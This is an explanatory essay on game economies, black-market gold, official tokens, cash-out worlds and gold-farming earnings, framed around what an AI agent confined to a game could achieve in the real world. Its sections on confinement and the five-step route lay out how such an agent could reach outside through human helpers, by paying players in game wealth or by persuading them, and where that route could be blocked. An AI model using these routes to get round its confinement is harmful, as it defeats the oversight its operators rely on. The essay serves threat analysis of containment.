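# What an agent confined to a virtual economy can do in the real world

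## What is a virtual economy, and when is an agent confined to one?

A virtual economy is the production, trade and ownership of scarce goods and money inside an online game or virtual world. The largest are in massively multiplayer games, where thousands of people share a world that keeps running after a player logs off. Players gather raw materials, make goods from them, sell the goods to each other and save the proceeds. A company, called the operator, runs the game, holds its database and sets its rules.

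An AI agent that can act only inside such a game could still affect the real world through the other players, who are real people. Its own actions are limited to things like mining imaginary ore and selling imaginary ships, but some players pay ordinary money for game money, and any of them can read a message and act on it outside the game. How much an agent could do through them depends first on how these economies work.

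EVE Online, a science-fiction game of spaceships, mining and war, has one of the most closely studied virtual economies. The Icelandic company Fenris Creations, formerly CCP, operates the game. The game's currency is the interstellar kredit, or ISK.

### How a game makes things scarce

A ship in EVE is an entry in a database, and the operator could copy it a million times at almost no cost. It is scarce only because the rules make players work for it. Players mine ore from asteroids, refine it into minerals and build ships from them. The operator decides how much ore there is.

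In the game's early years, the operator once stocked a new asteroid belt with far too much zydrine, normally a rare mineral. According to Scientific American's *What Can Virtual-World Economists Tell Us about Real-World Economies?*, the price slid for six months, to half its usual level. The operator then changed the rules so that players could refine less zydrine from other materials, and players hoarded the mineral until the price levelled out. Eyjólfur Guðmundsson, the game's first economist, took the episode as proof that the market worked, but it shows at least as well how much the market depends on the operator's settings.

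Goods leave EVE Online's economy mainly when somebody destroys them. The player Simon Chui points out in *The Counterintuitive Economy of EVE Online* (2021) that nothing in the game rusts or rots and characters never have to eat. A player with no enemies can therefore accumulate wealth for years without paying for upkeep.

Money follows a separate circuit. New ISK appears when a player destroys computer-controlled pirates and collects the bounty, or sells certain kinds of loot to buyers that are themselves part of the game. No other player pays for this; the game simply credits the wallet. Designers call these sources faucets, and in EVE Online's *Monthly Economic Report* (2026) for March the operator put the total flow from them 17 percent above the month before. The drains, or sinks, are mostly taxes, fees and purchases from game-run sellers. EVE University, a wiki that players write, gives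 a base broker's fee of 3 percent in game-run stations and a base sales tax of 7.5 percent. A beginner who sells a ship there for 100 million ISK therefore keeps 89.5 million, and the other 10.5 million ceases to exist. (Training the character in trade lowers both rates.)

Losing a ship, by contrast, destroys no money. The owner buys a replacement from another player and the ISK changes hands, as Engadget's *EVE Evolved* (2010) explained.

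Chui argues that the rate at which players can earn new money from the game sets the going wage for everything else in it. Suppose hunting pirates brings in 50 million ISK an hour. If mining pays better, hunters take up mining, ore floods the market and its price falls; if mining pays worse, they go back to hunting. This assumes that players care most about income, which many don't, and prices have moved much more than one would expect from this argument. In EVE Online's *Monthly Economic Report* (2026) for February, mineral prices were down about 52 percent in a year and ship prices about 21 percent. Still, earning in the game does seem to depend on hours of play. A study of EVE that Tampere University summarises found that players' wealth correlated with the time they spent playing but had no strong relationship with the age of their accounts.

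### How players trade, and what the operator can see

Markets in these games work much like a stock exchange. *Market Interventions in a Large-Scale Virtual Economy* (Hogan-Hennessy, Xenopoulos and Silva, 2022) describes the Grand Exchange in Old School RuneScape, a fantasy game run by the British company Jagex. The exchange takes offers for roughly four thousand kinds of item and matches them in the order they arrive. If a seller has listed a bow at 100 gold and a buyer then offers 120, the buyer gets the bow for 100 and the other 20 back. The exchange also limits how many of each item a player can buy in four hours. Jagex taxes sales, and has since raised the rate from 1 to 2 percent to curb inflation, according to PC Gamer's *American RuneScape players are recreating the Boston Tea Party*. Jagex deletes much of this gold. It uses some to buy certain items from players, which it also deletes,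 according to GamesRadar's *Defying the British dev behind their MMO's casual doubling of our taxes*.

Hogan-Hennessy and his co-authors counted an average of 4.5 trillion gold pieces' worth of trade a day between August 2021 and August 2022, which they valued at $6.5 million. They based the exchange rate, about $1.45 per million gold, on the bond, an item that Jagex sells for real money and players resell for gold. Their data cover about three quarters of accounts, so the true turnover was probably higher. But turnover counts the same gold each time it passes between players, so it doesn't show how much cash anyone could take out. EVE is comparably busy. The Nosy Gamer's *EVE Online's Monthly Economic Report For February 2026* (2026) put players' spending that month at 777.3 trillion ISK, with an average of 24,518 people logged in at once.

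The operator of a game like this knows things about its economy that no finance ministry knows about a country's. Fenris publishes monthly figures for what players mined, built and destroyed, and for the velocity of ISK, meaning how quickly the money changes hands. *Friday Bullet Points on Saturday About EVE Online During the Seasonal News* (wilhelm2451, 2026), a blogger's digest of the October figures, reports a 10 percent drop in the gas that players collected in one type of space and lists the star systems where the two largest battles took place. The operator also tracks inactive accounts and excludes their ISK from its count of the money supply after 90 days.

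The operator can also change what it records. Under the policy in EVE Online's *Monthly Ban Report- June 2026* (2026), the operator takes back the value of any ISK or goods that a player bought for real money, even if this leaves the player's wallet below zero. It also bans all the accounts it associates with an offender, including those not used to break the rules.

The database records only half of such a deal. It holds the gift of a billion ISK from one character to another, with the time and the names, but not the bank transfer that paid for it or the conversation on another company's chat service in which the two players agreed the price. The operator has to infer those, and it does so with a modest staff. The Nosy Gamer's *Fenris Creations Announces A Second Round Of Layoffs In Three Weeks* (2026) found an average of 167 positions at the Icelandic company in 2025 and 87 at its British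 arm, across all the work of making and running games.

### What confinement means

A confined agent is an AI system that can take only the actions a player can take inside the game. In EVE it could fly, mine, build, trade, fight, and write to other players through the in-game chat and mail. It could not open a web browser, hold a bank account or pay with a card. Scarr reported in *EVE Online Puts the Hardest Part of “Living Games” to the Test* (2026) that Google DeepMind already uses EVE for AI research, so an agent in EVE is plausible.

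Confinement to a game differs from the technical isolation of a computer. Engineers isolate a computer by cutting or filtering its connections so that a program on it cannot reach other machines, and they worry about bugs that would let the program out. Confinement to a game limits what the agent may do, and it can fail without any bug, because the software is working as intended when an agent sells a ship to a player in Leeds or persuades him to do something. Complete isolation cannot replace confinement, because an agent on a computer with no connections has nobody to play with. Even if the software is perfect and the agent never tampers with it, we still have to ask what the agent could bring about through other people's choices.

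The operator's rules do not settle that question either. EVE's terms forbid selling ISK for real money, but the software allows players to transfer ISK to other characters, and a transfer made as part of a sale looks the same in the game as a gift. An agent limited to what the software allows players to do could therefore still break the terms, unless somebody also builds in a limit to what the terms permit.

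### How tight is the boundary?

*Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, uses the term "sandbox economy" for a set of linked markets in which AI agents trade with one another on people's behalf. It classifies these economies by origin and permeability. An economy's origin is deliberate if somebody designs it and accidental if it arises by itself as people adopt the technology. Its permeability is the extent to which developments inside can influence the outside, and vice versa. The two dimensions are independent, so a deliberately built economy may be permeable and an accidental one fairly impermeable. An accidental, fully permeable sandbox would amount to AI agents simply taking part in the human economy, which is roughly where Tomašev and colleagues think things are heading.

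They argue that "a fully impermeable sandbox would be useless," because its agents will have to deal with people and ordinary businesses, which want ordinary money. Even a special currency for agents would have to be exchangeable for it somewhere.

That seems right for agents that book holidays or run laboratories, two of the paper's examples. It is less convincing for a closed test world, whose value lies in what researchers learn by watching it. The paper itself includes impermeable economies built for safe experiments among the possibilities. Information still leaves such a world, and researchers may act on it, but money need not leave. The argument is also conceptual. Tomašev and colleagues do not measure any boundary, and only cases can show how much gets through in practice.

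Game operators have run economies with their own currencies for decades, and they have treated the boundary with the real economy in different ways. Scientific American described two virtual worlds, Second Life and Entropia Universe, whose currencies players could cash out; Entropia fixed its rate at ten of its dollars to one American dollar. EVE's operator forbids cashing out. In October 2026 alone, according to figures that wilhelm2451 relays, it removed 3.2 trillion ISK from players involved in illicit sales. Players continue the trade even though the operator can delete any object in its world. This fits another remark in the DeepMind paper, that permeability results from many people's choices and is not under any single actor's control.

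### Five steps from game wealth to an effect

For money to carry an agent's influence out of a game, five things have to happen:

1. Earn: the agent gathers game money or goods.
2. Transfer: it hands them to the character of whoever is buying.
3. Convert: the buyer pays somebody in ordinary money or cryptocurrency. This is the cash-out.
4. Spend: whoever holds that money buys something with it, such as a service or time on a rented computer.
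5. Act: the purchase changes something in the world that the agent set out to change.

Earning and transferring are ordinary play. An agent can even look for customers in the game, and the June ban report gives automated chat messages advertising illicit sales as an example of an offence the operator has to classify. Conversion, however, requires someone else to have opened a bank account or cryptocurrency wallet to receive the payment, because a confined agent can neither open one nor see what is in it.

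Spending and acting should be treated separately because money by itself accomplishes little. For example, if an agent's ISK ends up as dollars in a stranger's account, the agent has made the stranger richer without getting anything done.

Completing the whole route is less likely than completing its hardest step. If *p*₁ to *p*₅ are the chances of completing each step, given that the earlier ones succeeded, the chance of completing the route is *p*₁ × *p*₂ × *p*₃ × *p*₄ × *p*₅. With four steps at 90 percent and one at 1 percent, that is about 0.7 percent. Anyone who wants to block the route can therefore concentrate on only one step, provided there is no way around it.

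An agent confined to a virtual economy might still affect the real world by persuading a player to do something, without any money changing hands. Players have already plotted real-world actions for in-game reasons. *Gaming more than a Space Oddity*, an article in the University of Melbourne's Pursuit, mentions in one sentence that some EVE players plotted to cut the power to an enemy's house in London so that he would miss a coming battle. The article doesn't report that the power was cut, but the motive it describes was victory in the game, with no cash-out involved.

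Or the agent might offer in-game rewards for work. For example, a player who wants a rare ship does a job outside the game, and the agent hands over the ship. Because the worker wants the game wealth for its own sake, the agent skips conversion and spending, and no bank handles a payment. The remaining steps are earning, transfer and action.

### The outside helper

Each of these routes works only if an outside helper takes part. An outside helper is a person, company or account outside the game, such as the recipient of a payment or the player who carries out a request. Helpers need not know what they are helping with. A buyer of ISK may think the seller is an ordinary player, and a payment company sees only a routine payment.

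For any case of farming, theft, fraud or laundering, we should therefore ask which steps someone could have completed through in-game actions alone and which needed someone outside the game. This matters because almost all the evidence concerns humans, who are not confined. A professional gold farmer can complete all five steps without an accomplice because they also have a bank account and a home address. A confined agent with the same skill at the game could get only as far as the transfer, unless it already had a helper or could find one among the players it meets.

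## Why does game money have a price outside the game?

Most operators forbid players to sell game money for cash. It still has a cash price because players with time to earn it can sell it to players who would rather pay. *No Silk Road for Online Gamers!* (2018), a study of black markets in online games, traces the trade to players who want stronger characters without spending long hours building them up.

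In *World of Warcraft and the battle against black market gold*, one such player, a Eurogamer writer, describes buying gold. In 2005 he wanted a skeletal horse in World of Warcraft, a fantasy game run by Blizzard, and could not save enough gold for it, so he paid a website £100 for 1,000 gold. A friend of his kept buying gold for years because, he said, he had the money but lacked the patience. The friend reckons he has spent "thousands" of pounds.

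Suppose the friend would pay up to $10 to avoid an hour of gathering gold, and another player would do the hour for $3. At any price in between, both are better off. A ban adds the risk that either of them could lose an account, but it prevents the sale only if that risk costs the two of them more than $7 combined. Otherwise it narrows the range of prices they can agree on.

Buyers pay for game money outside the game. The Eurogamer writer confirmed his order by phone, and about an hour later the gold arrived in his in-game mailbox. He discussed it with friends only on chat programs that Blizzard did not run. An operator could eliminate the price by preventing players from transferring anything to each other, but that would also stop them from trading within the game.

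### Convertible in law and in practice

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), the intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering, tried to sort these currencies in *Virtual Currencies* (2014). The report calls a virtual currency convertible if it has an equivalent value in ordinary money and people can exchange it back and forth. Bitcoin and the Linden dollar, the currency of the virtual world Second Life, are examples. A non-convertible currency belongs to one domain, such as a game, whose rules forbid exchanging it for ordinary money. World of Warcraft gold is an example.

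Under these definitions, a currency is convertible if people exchange it in practice and non-convertible if the operator's rules forbid the exchange. According to the FATF, a currency stays convertible only while some people offer to exchange it and others accept. World of Warcraft gold meets both definitions, because people exchange it every day even though Blizzard forbids it.

The FATF acknowledges that a robust black market may in practice turn a non-convertible currency into a convertible one, and notes that several exchanges already converted World of Warcraft gold this way. It also lists Project Entropia Dollars as non-convertible, which seems inconsistent with the withdrawals their operator has paid out over the years. The "non-convertible" label is therefore a poor guide to whether an agent's earnings could become cash.

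Players of the shooting game Counter-Strike can sell its skins, which are cosmetic weapon finishes, for real money, even though the main market doesn't pay out cash. That market belongs to Steam, the game store of the American company Valve. According to *CSTrader* (2026), a paper that uses the skin market to test AI trading, Steam takes about 15 percent of each sale and credits the rest to a balance that the seller can spend on Steam but cannot withdraw. Players can still transfer the skins themselves, so sellers who want cash sell them to other players on outside platforms.

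### How an official token sets a price

Some operators have responded by selling game money themselves, indirectly. They do it through an official exchange token, an item that the operator sells for real money and players resell for game money. EVE Online adopted one, PLEX, in 2008, RuneScape followed with the bond in 2013 and World of Warcraft with the WoW Token in 2015. Using Eurogamer's figures for America shortly after the launch, a WoW Token sale went like this:

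1. A player with money bought a token from Blizzard for $20.
2. She put it up for sale on the in-game auction house, which set the price by supply and demand, say at 25,000 gold.
3. A player with plenty of gold bought it, and she received the 25,000.
4. He redeemed the token for 30 days of subscription. He could not resell it.

A player who buys a token for $20 and sells it for 25,000 gold has in effect bought gold at 80 cents per thousand. The official price of game money is the token's price in dollars divided by its price in gold. Blizzard keeps the $20, and the player who supplied the gold gets a month of play but no cash. For this reason, *Understanding Currencies in Video Games* (2022) classes World of Warcraft gold since 2015 as unidirectional, meaning that players can buy it with money but cannot officially sell it for money.

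It can still pay for things that would otherwise cost money. The Jagex post *An Important Message from Mod MMG* told RuneScape players that they would be able to redeem bonds for membership, and that Jagex planned to accept them for charitable donations and perhaps for merchandise. Players could also use bonds to buy tickets to RuneFest, the company's convention. A week after bonds launched, another Jagex post, *Bonds*, reported that they had paid for almost 10 percent of the RuneFest tickets sold so far, and that one clan had pooled its bonds to send a member who could not afford to go.

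An agent with enough gold could use a token to pay for its own membership, so nobody else would have to keep paying for it. On the 2013 terms, it could also have helped to pay for someone's trip to a convention. Both are effects outside the game that don't require selling gold for real money. But the operator decides what a token can buy and can remove options at any time.

### Why illegal gold is cheaper

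A token caps the black-market price, because few people will pay more for gold that could get them banned than for gold that can't. Competition among sellers pushes the price down towards its floor, which is what it costs them to produce the gold or buy it from farmers.

The Eurogamer writer's friend paid about $300 for 300,000 gold a month before the article appeared. About two weeks after the WoW Token launched, the same amount cost about $160. Buying it through Blizzard would have cost between $240 and $300 in America, but only about €133 to €171 in Europe, where each token sold for more gold. This is only one buyer's experience, and the article does not give his region, so it is unclear how good a deal he could have had.

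Hogan-Hennessy and colleagues tracked the prices of seven illicit sellers of Old School RuneScape gold around the end of 2021 and compared them with the price implied by a $6.99 bond. The illicit price averaged about 49.5 cents per million gold, and every seller's price stayed between 45 and 58 cents.

The official price is less certain, because the paper puts the average at $4.17 per million gold in its section on illicit trade but uses $1.45 in its estimate of total turnover. A bond would have to sell for about 1.7 million gold at the first price and 4.8 million at the second, and those can't both be typical. Illegal gold was much cheaper than official gold in either case, by 88 percent at the first price or 66 percent at the second.

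The paper also found that the official price swung widely while the illicit price hardly moved. Many sellers with similar costs seem to have been competing at prices close to those costs. If they had been taking a fixed percentage off the official price, the two prices would have risen and fallen together. Hogan-Hennessy and colleagues also point out that the sellers didn't raise their prices when Jagex began taxing sales on the game's exchange, but I would not read much into that because the tax was 1 percent, or about half a cent per million gold.

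At 49.5 cents per million, an agent would have to hand over about 200 million gold for someone outside the game to collect $100, and more if a reseller took a share.

### Did tokens shrink the black market?

Operators hoped that tokens would drive illegal sellers out of business. Ion Hazzikostas, World of Warcraft's lead designer, told Eurogamer that the token was meant to compete with those sellers and, with luck, undercut them. Mod MMG promised RuneScape players a game "free of bots and gold farmers."

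Jagex's Mod Pips reported that in the first week of bonds, the wealth that gold farmers brought into the game fell by 81 percent, the number of real-money trades by 61 percent and the value of those trades by 63 percent. A month later a Jagex press release, which Ten Ton Hammer (2013) reprinted, announced the "near total eradication" of gold farming and cited the same 81 percent.

We cannot tell from those figures how much the bonds achieved. In the week of the launch, Jagex also upgraded its tool for analysing trades, and a few days later it banned tens of thousands of accounts. Sellers may also have held back for a week to see what would happen. Jagex was counting trades that people try to hide from it, and it earned money from the bonds, which were the alternative to those trades. The trade did survive in Old School RuneScape, the separate version of the game where Hogan-Hennessy and colleagues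 found their seven sellers eight years later.

Some players objected from the start that bonds could not work if black-market gold was cheaper. Mod Pips replied that bonds did not need to match the illegal price, because they met the demand that gold farmers would otherwise serve. He was probably right about buyers who would pay extra for safety. Buyers who care most about price still have a reason to use the black market, and the size of the discount suggests that sellers there were still competing for them.

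Other games had similar results. Eurogamer, drawing on the blogger NosyGamer, reports that PLEX drove down the black-market price of EVE's currency without ending the sales. A Chinese company of about 60 people that sells World of Warcraft gold admitted that the token had hurt its business. A spokesman for G2G, a marketplace where players sell gold to each other, said he had seen little effect, since many players would still rather have cash than a token, even at a lower price. He had an interest in saying so, but his reason is sound, because a token gives buyers of gold a legal option without giving sellers a way to get cash.

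Blizzard came to expect less of the token. It had long resisted adding the token to World of Warcraft Classic, its re-release of older versions of the game, but eventually added it in the Wrath of the Lich King version. In *Thoughts on WoW Token in Wrath Classic*, Blizzard said it could not reduce the demand for gold and called the fight against illicit sellers "an unwinnable war as long as there is money to be made." The token was one tool among many for making the trade less profitable. Players who replied were mostly hostile, and several suspected that Blizzard mainly wanted the revenue.

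Tokens seem to lower the price of game money sold illegally and win over some cautious buyers. Nobody outside the companies can say how much tokens reduce the volume of illegal sales, because even Hogan-Hennessy and colleagues could observe only prices.

### Worlds that pay out by design

A few operators let players turn game money into ordinary money. The table gives the main terms from Linden Lab's help pages for Second Life, MindArk's *Withdrawal* page for Entropia Universe, and the developer guide for Roblox, a platform where users build games for each other.

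| World | Rate | Smallest withdrawal | Who can receive the money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second Life | Floats; roughly 250 Linden dollars to $1 | $3 plus fees | The account holder, after an identity check |
| Entropia Universe | Fixed; 10 Project Entropia Dollars (PED) to $1 | 1,000 PED ($100) | The account holder, at a bank account in the same name |
| Roblox | $0.0038 per Robux; $0.0054 for some spending by American adults | 30,000 Robux ($114 at the standard rate) | A creator aged 13 or over, under their legal name and with a tax form |

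Second Life comes closest to having an ordinary currency market. Residents sell Linden dollars to each other on an exchange called the LindeX. Linden Lab does not fix the rate, and the Linden dollar had fallen by about 5 percent in 2025 because supply exceeded demand, according to modemworld.me's *An Update from Linden Lab* (2025). The same blog's *LL announce fee changes for Second Life land and Lindex* (2023) reports that Linden Lab adopted a rate of 250 Linden dollars to the US dollar for land payments and charges a 5 percent fee on sales. Withdrawing the proceeds costs another 5 percent. A resident who sells 25,000 Linden dollars at that rate gets $100, keeps $95 after the first fee and receives $90.25 after the second.

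Before paying a Second Life user, Linden Lab may require a name, address, date of birth and social security number, or a government document from people who aren't American citizens, according to *I submitted my information to Tilia*. Linden Lab founded Tilia, a licensed payments company, and sold it to the Singaporean firm Thunes in June 2025. At about the time of J.P. Morgan's investment in 2022, Tilia had paid Second Life's users more than $86 million over twelve months, according to modemworld.me's *LL completes Tilia sale to Thunes* (2025).

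Entropia Universe pays more slowly. MindArk processes each withdrawal by hand and takes about 50 business days, mainly because players deposit money by credit card and a fraudulent deposit may not be discovered for two months. Its fee is 1 percent with a minimum of $10, so the smallest withdrawal loses a tenth of its value. When Linden Lab began making Second Life payouts in real time, fraudsters targeted the company and it did not catch them all, so it worked on account security before trying again.

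Players withdraw far less money from Entropia than they win in it. In *Metrics of A Virtual World with Boundless Opportunities* (2025), MindArk put the cash value of the loot players take from monsters at about $200 million a year. Over 22 years, players had deposited $242 million and withdrawn $64 million. Withdrawals averaged about $2.9 million a year, or 26 cents for each dollar deposited. Players evidently spend most of their winnings inside the game, and as a group they lose money.

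Roblox pays out much more, over $1.5 billion in 2025 according to Roblox (2026), but only for Robux that creators earned by making things, such as games, items sold within games or clothes for avatars. Robux from trading, reselling items or another user's transfer do not qualify. An agent that could only play and trade therefore could not cash out any of its Robux, but one with access to the tools for building games might be able to. The higher rate, which began in June 2026, applies only to certain purchases by Americans who have verified that they are adults, and only in games that meet Roblox's *U.S. 18+ exchange rate* criteria.

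Money in blockchain games consists of crypto tokens that people can sell on outside exchanges without going through the game's operator, so any identity check is up to the exchange. However, token prices can collapse. In June 2026, the token of Decentraland, a blockchain-based virtual world, was nearly 99 percent below its peak, according to Revolut's *Decentraland Price*.

In a virtual world that pays out real money, a confined agent does not need to find an illegal buyer, but it still needs an outside helper to receive the money. The identity checks in Second Life and Entropia establish who the helper is, but not who or what earned the money. A helper who registered honestly and let an agent play on the account could pass them.

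### What the law makes of a sale

Breaking a game operator's rules does not necessarily break the law. Žaidimų valiuta, a small Lithuanian partnership that resold RuneScape gold, went before the EU's highest court over a tax bill. It bought the gold from players and companies and resold it at a higher price. It charged no value added tax (VAT), on the grounds that trading in virtual currency is exempt. The Lithuanian tax authority disagreed and assessed €46,688 in VAT, according to KPMG's *EU* (2026).

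The firm's argument relied on an earlier judgment, *Hedqvist*, in which the Court of Justice had exempted the exchange of bitcoin for traditional currency. On 5 March 2026, in case C-472/24, the Court refused to extend this exemption to game gold. It reasoned that players can use the coins only within the game and cannot pay for real goods or services with them, according to the Lithuanian Tax Disputes Commission's *The ECJ has ruled that the sale of gold coins* (2026). The Court also rejected the firm's fallback argument that gold was a kind of voucher. A voucher entitles its holder to a further good or service, but PwC's *ECJ* (2026) explains that, under the ruling, gold is itself the electronic service the customer buys.

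The seller therefore owes VAT on the full price. Suppose a reseller buys gold from players for €90 and sells it to a customer in Lithuania for €100. At Lithuania's 21 percent rate, €17.36 of the €100 is tax, so the reseller loses money. If the law taxed only the €10 margin, as it does for many second-hand goods, the tax would be €1.74. According to Simmons & Simmons' *VAT treatment of in-game currencies* (2026), the Advocate General, who advises the Court, had raised the possibility of applying the second-hand rules to such sales, but the Court did not comment on it.

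The judgment implies that reselling RuneScape gold is an ordinary trade for VAT purposes. It does not require Jagex to allow the trade or settle what gold is in other areas of law, such as theft, the issue in the English case *R v Lakeman*. It also does not contradict the FATF, whose practical test is whether people exchange a currency for money. People do exchange RuneScape gold for money, but they cannot pay for things with it outside the game, which is what the Court considered.

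South Korea's Game Industry Promotion Act makes it an offence to deal commercially in certain kinds of game money and items, including those from gambling-style games and those produced with unauthorised software. The ban does not cover an ordinary player who occasionally sells gold earned by hand. It would probably cover gold that an AI agent gathered without the game operator's approval, so anyone who sold that gold could be committing a crime even where a player could legally sell gold earned by hand.

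## How much real money have farmers and bots taken out?

Gold farming means playing a game to gather its money or items for sale to other players. It has probably brought in billions of dollars over the years, though the players doing the work received only a small part of that. *Current Analysis and Future Research Agenda on "Gold Farming"* (Heeks, 2008) reports that South Korean internet cafés were turning into gold farms by 2001, and that by the next year an American firm was paying players in Mexico to do the same work. Most of the business then moved to China. The trade still continues, and in October *Engaging in RMT is not worth putting your account at risk* (Williams and Whitelock, 2026) reported that Blizzard was threatening people who buy gold in World of Warcraft: Forever with permanent bans.

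### Who gets what from a sale

Heeks collected what reporters and researchers had found about Chinese farms between 2004 and 2007. Pay averaged about $145 a month, usually with meals and a dormitory bed. Those who had visited farms described 12-hour shifts, seven days a week, which works out to about 40 cents an hour. Almost all the workers were men in their late teens or early twenties. Some had come from the countryside to look for work, and others were unemployed locals or students.

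The buyers were older and richer. On the EverQuest II servers that had an official market, the average buyer was 34, against 25 for players in general. Heeks cites a survey of mostly Western players in which 22 percent had bought game money.

Farmers rarely dealt with these customers directly. Lehdonvirta and Ernkvist, in *Knowledge Map of the Virtual Economy* (2011), a study for the World Bank, traced a $100 order of World of Warcraft gold through the companies in between. The customer is invented, but the amounts are estimates from their survey and interviews:

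1. The player orders on a retailer's website and pays through PayPal, which takes $2.
2. The retailer, a Chinese company with about 500 employees, checks the order for fraud. It has no gold in stock, so it offers $68 for the gold on a site where farms look for orders, and keeps $30.
3. A farm with ten workers delivers the gold. It has $45 left after wages, out of which it pays for rent, electricity and new accounts when Blizzard closes the old ones.
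4. The worker who gathered the gold earns $23.

Middlemen had taken more a few years earlier. In one case from 2007, a worker received $1.25 for 100 gold, the farm sold it for $3 and the player paid $8, so the middlemen kept 62 percent. Prices from 2006 give the same percentage. Heeks concludes that middlemen took half, farms a third and workers a sixth, but he seems to have counted the worker's wage twice in the 2007 case, so the middlemen's share was probably higher than he thought.

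Farms put up with this because they could not sell the gold themselves. Their owners rarely had the English or marketing skills to find foreign customers, and Chinese companies could not easily accept electronic payments from abroad. Retailers also had to pay for advertising. A single click on an ad for "wow gold" could cost them $6 to $8, and they often lost money on a customer's first order.

Software was already doing much of the gathering. One expert told Lehdonvirta and Ernkvist that bot farms, which use programs to play many copies of a game at once, supplied 50 percent of the game money that retailers sold. People playing by hand supplied 30 percent, and hackers stole the other 20 percent from players' accounts. A bot farm needed perhaps a tenth of the staff of a manual one. These are one person's estimates, but Lehdonvirta and Ernkvist's other informants also described most Chinese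 farms as rooms of computers watched by a few people.

### How large was the trade?

Nobody kept accounts for the industry, so every estimate of its size is a product of a few uncertain numbers. Heeks first estimated that Western players spent an average of $10 a year on farmers' services, including those who spent nothing. Multiplied by 20 million subscribers to online games, that makes $200 million a year. He also made an estimate from wages, assuming 400,000 farmers earned $145 a month and doubling the wage bill to cover everything else, which makes $1.4 billion a year. With 150,000 farmers, his minimum, it would be about $520 million.

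Heeks settled on $500 million as his best guess and thought the true figure could well exceed $1 billion. The weakest part of his estimate is the number of farmers. He averaged press figures, most of them unexplained, then checked the result by extrapolating from reports of the number of farms in two Chinese cities. Scientific American's *Gaming for Profits* later put the trade at $1 billion a year or more and kept the figure of 400,000 workers. When the World Bank study came out, however, IFC (2011), part of the World Bank Group, announced only that more than 100,000 people were earning a living from online games and small online tasks combined.

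Lehdonvirta and Ernkvist estimated farmers' revenue from players' spending instead of counting workers. For each region, they multiplied the number of paying players by the share who bought from farmers and by the average amount those buyers spent in a year. In China, a quarter of the 69 million paying players spent an average of $87.50 each, for a total of $1.51 billion. Their world total for 2009 was $3.0 billion, about a quarter of what the games' operators earned.

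This total contains a mistake. The study puts average spending per buyer in rich countries at $369 a year, based on a Korean survey. For Europe, North America and Japan, where 22 percent of 30 million players buy, that gives $2.4 billion. The study lists $578 million, the amount you get with the Chinese figure of $87.50. Correcting this would raise the world total to about $4.9 billion. But the Korean figure may be a poor guide to Western players. Heeks cites American data that suggest buyers there spent only about $45 a year, which would make the world total $2.7 billion. The study's total of $3 billion may therefore be about right, partly by chance.

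This is what players paid, and farmers and bot operators received less. Game money made up a little over three quarters of sales, according to another of the study's informants, and most of the rest was payment for building up customers' characters. If four fifths of the game money came from farms and bots, and the producers' share was 60 to 70 percent, as the study estimates, the farmers and bot operators took in between $1.1 and $1.3 billion in 2009, before costs. That calculation combines several informants' guesses with a survey, so it is only a rough guide to the order of magnitude.

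A few people made more than $1 million. Heeks mentions a Chinese student in Japan who had made $1.3 million in two years by the time he was arrested in 2006, and had sent $850,000 of it home. The South Korean tax service caught an entrepreneur who had made $9.6 million between 2003 and 2006 from Chinese farmers playing Lineage II, a fantasy game.

Nobody appears to have published a newer estimate for the whole market along with a method. *No Silk Road for Online Gamers!* covers only the original Lineage and estimates its trade at about $60 million a year, based on cash prices on trading websites. The study also found that actual trade was only about 40 percent of the volume shown on those websites, which is a reason to distrust older estimates that added up listings.

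Counter-Strike skins lost as much as $2 billion in market value in late October 2025 after Valve changed the game's rules, according to Marinotti, a legal scholar at Indiana University. That figure reflects the prices of items players already owned, not a year's sales, and most owners could not have sold at those prices if they had all tried at once.

### What Venezuelan players earned

The best-documented hourly earnings come from Venezuela, where hyperinflation had made ordinary salaries almost worthless by the late 2010s. Venezuelans could play RuneScape on old computers with slow connections and sell its gold for dollars or cryptocurrency.

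*The Gold Game* (Caracas Chronicles, September 2017) calculated that a player who killed green dragons all day could earn about 50 cents an hour, five times the Venezuelan minimum wage. A farmer who supported himself and his mother told Kotaku Australia (October 2017) that he made $15 to $20 a week, which at that rate would take 30 to 40 hours. Most of the Venezuelans worked alone and played by hand, unlike workers on the Chinese farms.

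By January 2019, the monthly minimum wage was about $6.70. A player who gathered 500,000 gold an hour could earn that in less than two eight-hour shifts, according to the American Foreign Policy Council. In November, The Economist reported that players were making 500,000 to 2 million gold an hour and that a million was worth about 50 cents. Lampadia's *Economía de la fantasía* (2019), a Spanish translation of the article, puts a farmer's income at $40 a month, compared with a minimum wage of $7.50. By May 2020, the price had risen to 63 cents per million, according to an article from the gaming site Polygon, partly reprinted in The E-Sylum's *Venezuelan RuneScape Gamers Play to Survive* (2020). Websites charged customers that price, so farmers presumably received less.

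The hours are harder to establish than the prices. Verdict reports that the vast majority of these players work 16 hours a day. Even at 25 cents an hour, the bottom of The Economist's range, working those hours every day would earn $120 a month, three times the $40 reported. Perhaps few players worked that much for a whole month, or perhaps they lost much of their earnings to bans and middlemen.

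One former accountant, Martinez, told Polygon that he had earned $450 from RuneScape gold and used it to leave for Peru. He kept playing, saved another $1,000 and got his mother and girlfriend out of the country too. At roughly 50 cents per million gold, the total of $1,450 represents nearly 3 billion gold. Martinez needed customers, but he could collect the money and choose how to spend it himself.

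Since then, some Venezuelans have switched from selling gold to boosting, which means playing other people's characters for them. In Reason's *Venezuelan Victims of Socialism Are Using RuneScape To Make Money* (2026), a player said that boosting could bring in over $500 a week, while a job might pay at most about $150 plus bonuses. He started after a website bought his RuneScape account for $350 and then offered him work if he left a $250 deposit.

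Nobody has a reliable count of Venezuelan farmers, but there were enough to move prices in RuneScape. When power cuts took much of the country offline in March 2019, the trade volume of nature runes, a staple good in the game, fell by half, according to Reason.

### A budget for one farmer

The earnings of a farmer, or of a bot, can be estimated with one formula:

monthly money = hours played × units earned per hour × street price × (1 − share lost to bans) × (1 − middlemen's cut)

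Suppose a Venezuelan farmed RuneScape for 160 hours a month in late 2019, gathering a million gold an hour, which is within The Economist's range, and the gold sold for 50 cents per million. Suppose also that he lost 10 percent of the gold to bans, which is only an assumption, and that middlemen kept 30 percent, as the retailer did in the Chinese example. He would have made 160 × 1 × $0.50 × 0.9 × 0.7, or about $50 a month, which is reasonably close to the $40 that The Economist reported.

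A 10 percent increase in hours, gold per hour or price has the same effect on the result, so which term matters most depends on how much each can vary. The table shows the effect of changing one term at a time.

| Term | Worse case | Better case | Monthly money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours played | 80 | 480 | $25 to $151 |
| Gold per hour | 500,000 | 2 million | $25 to $101 |
| Price per million | 50 cents | 63 cents | $50 to $64 |
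| Share lost to bans | 50 percent | none | $28 to $56 |
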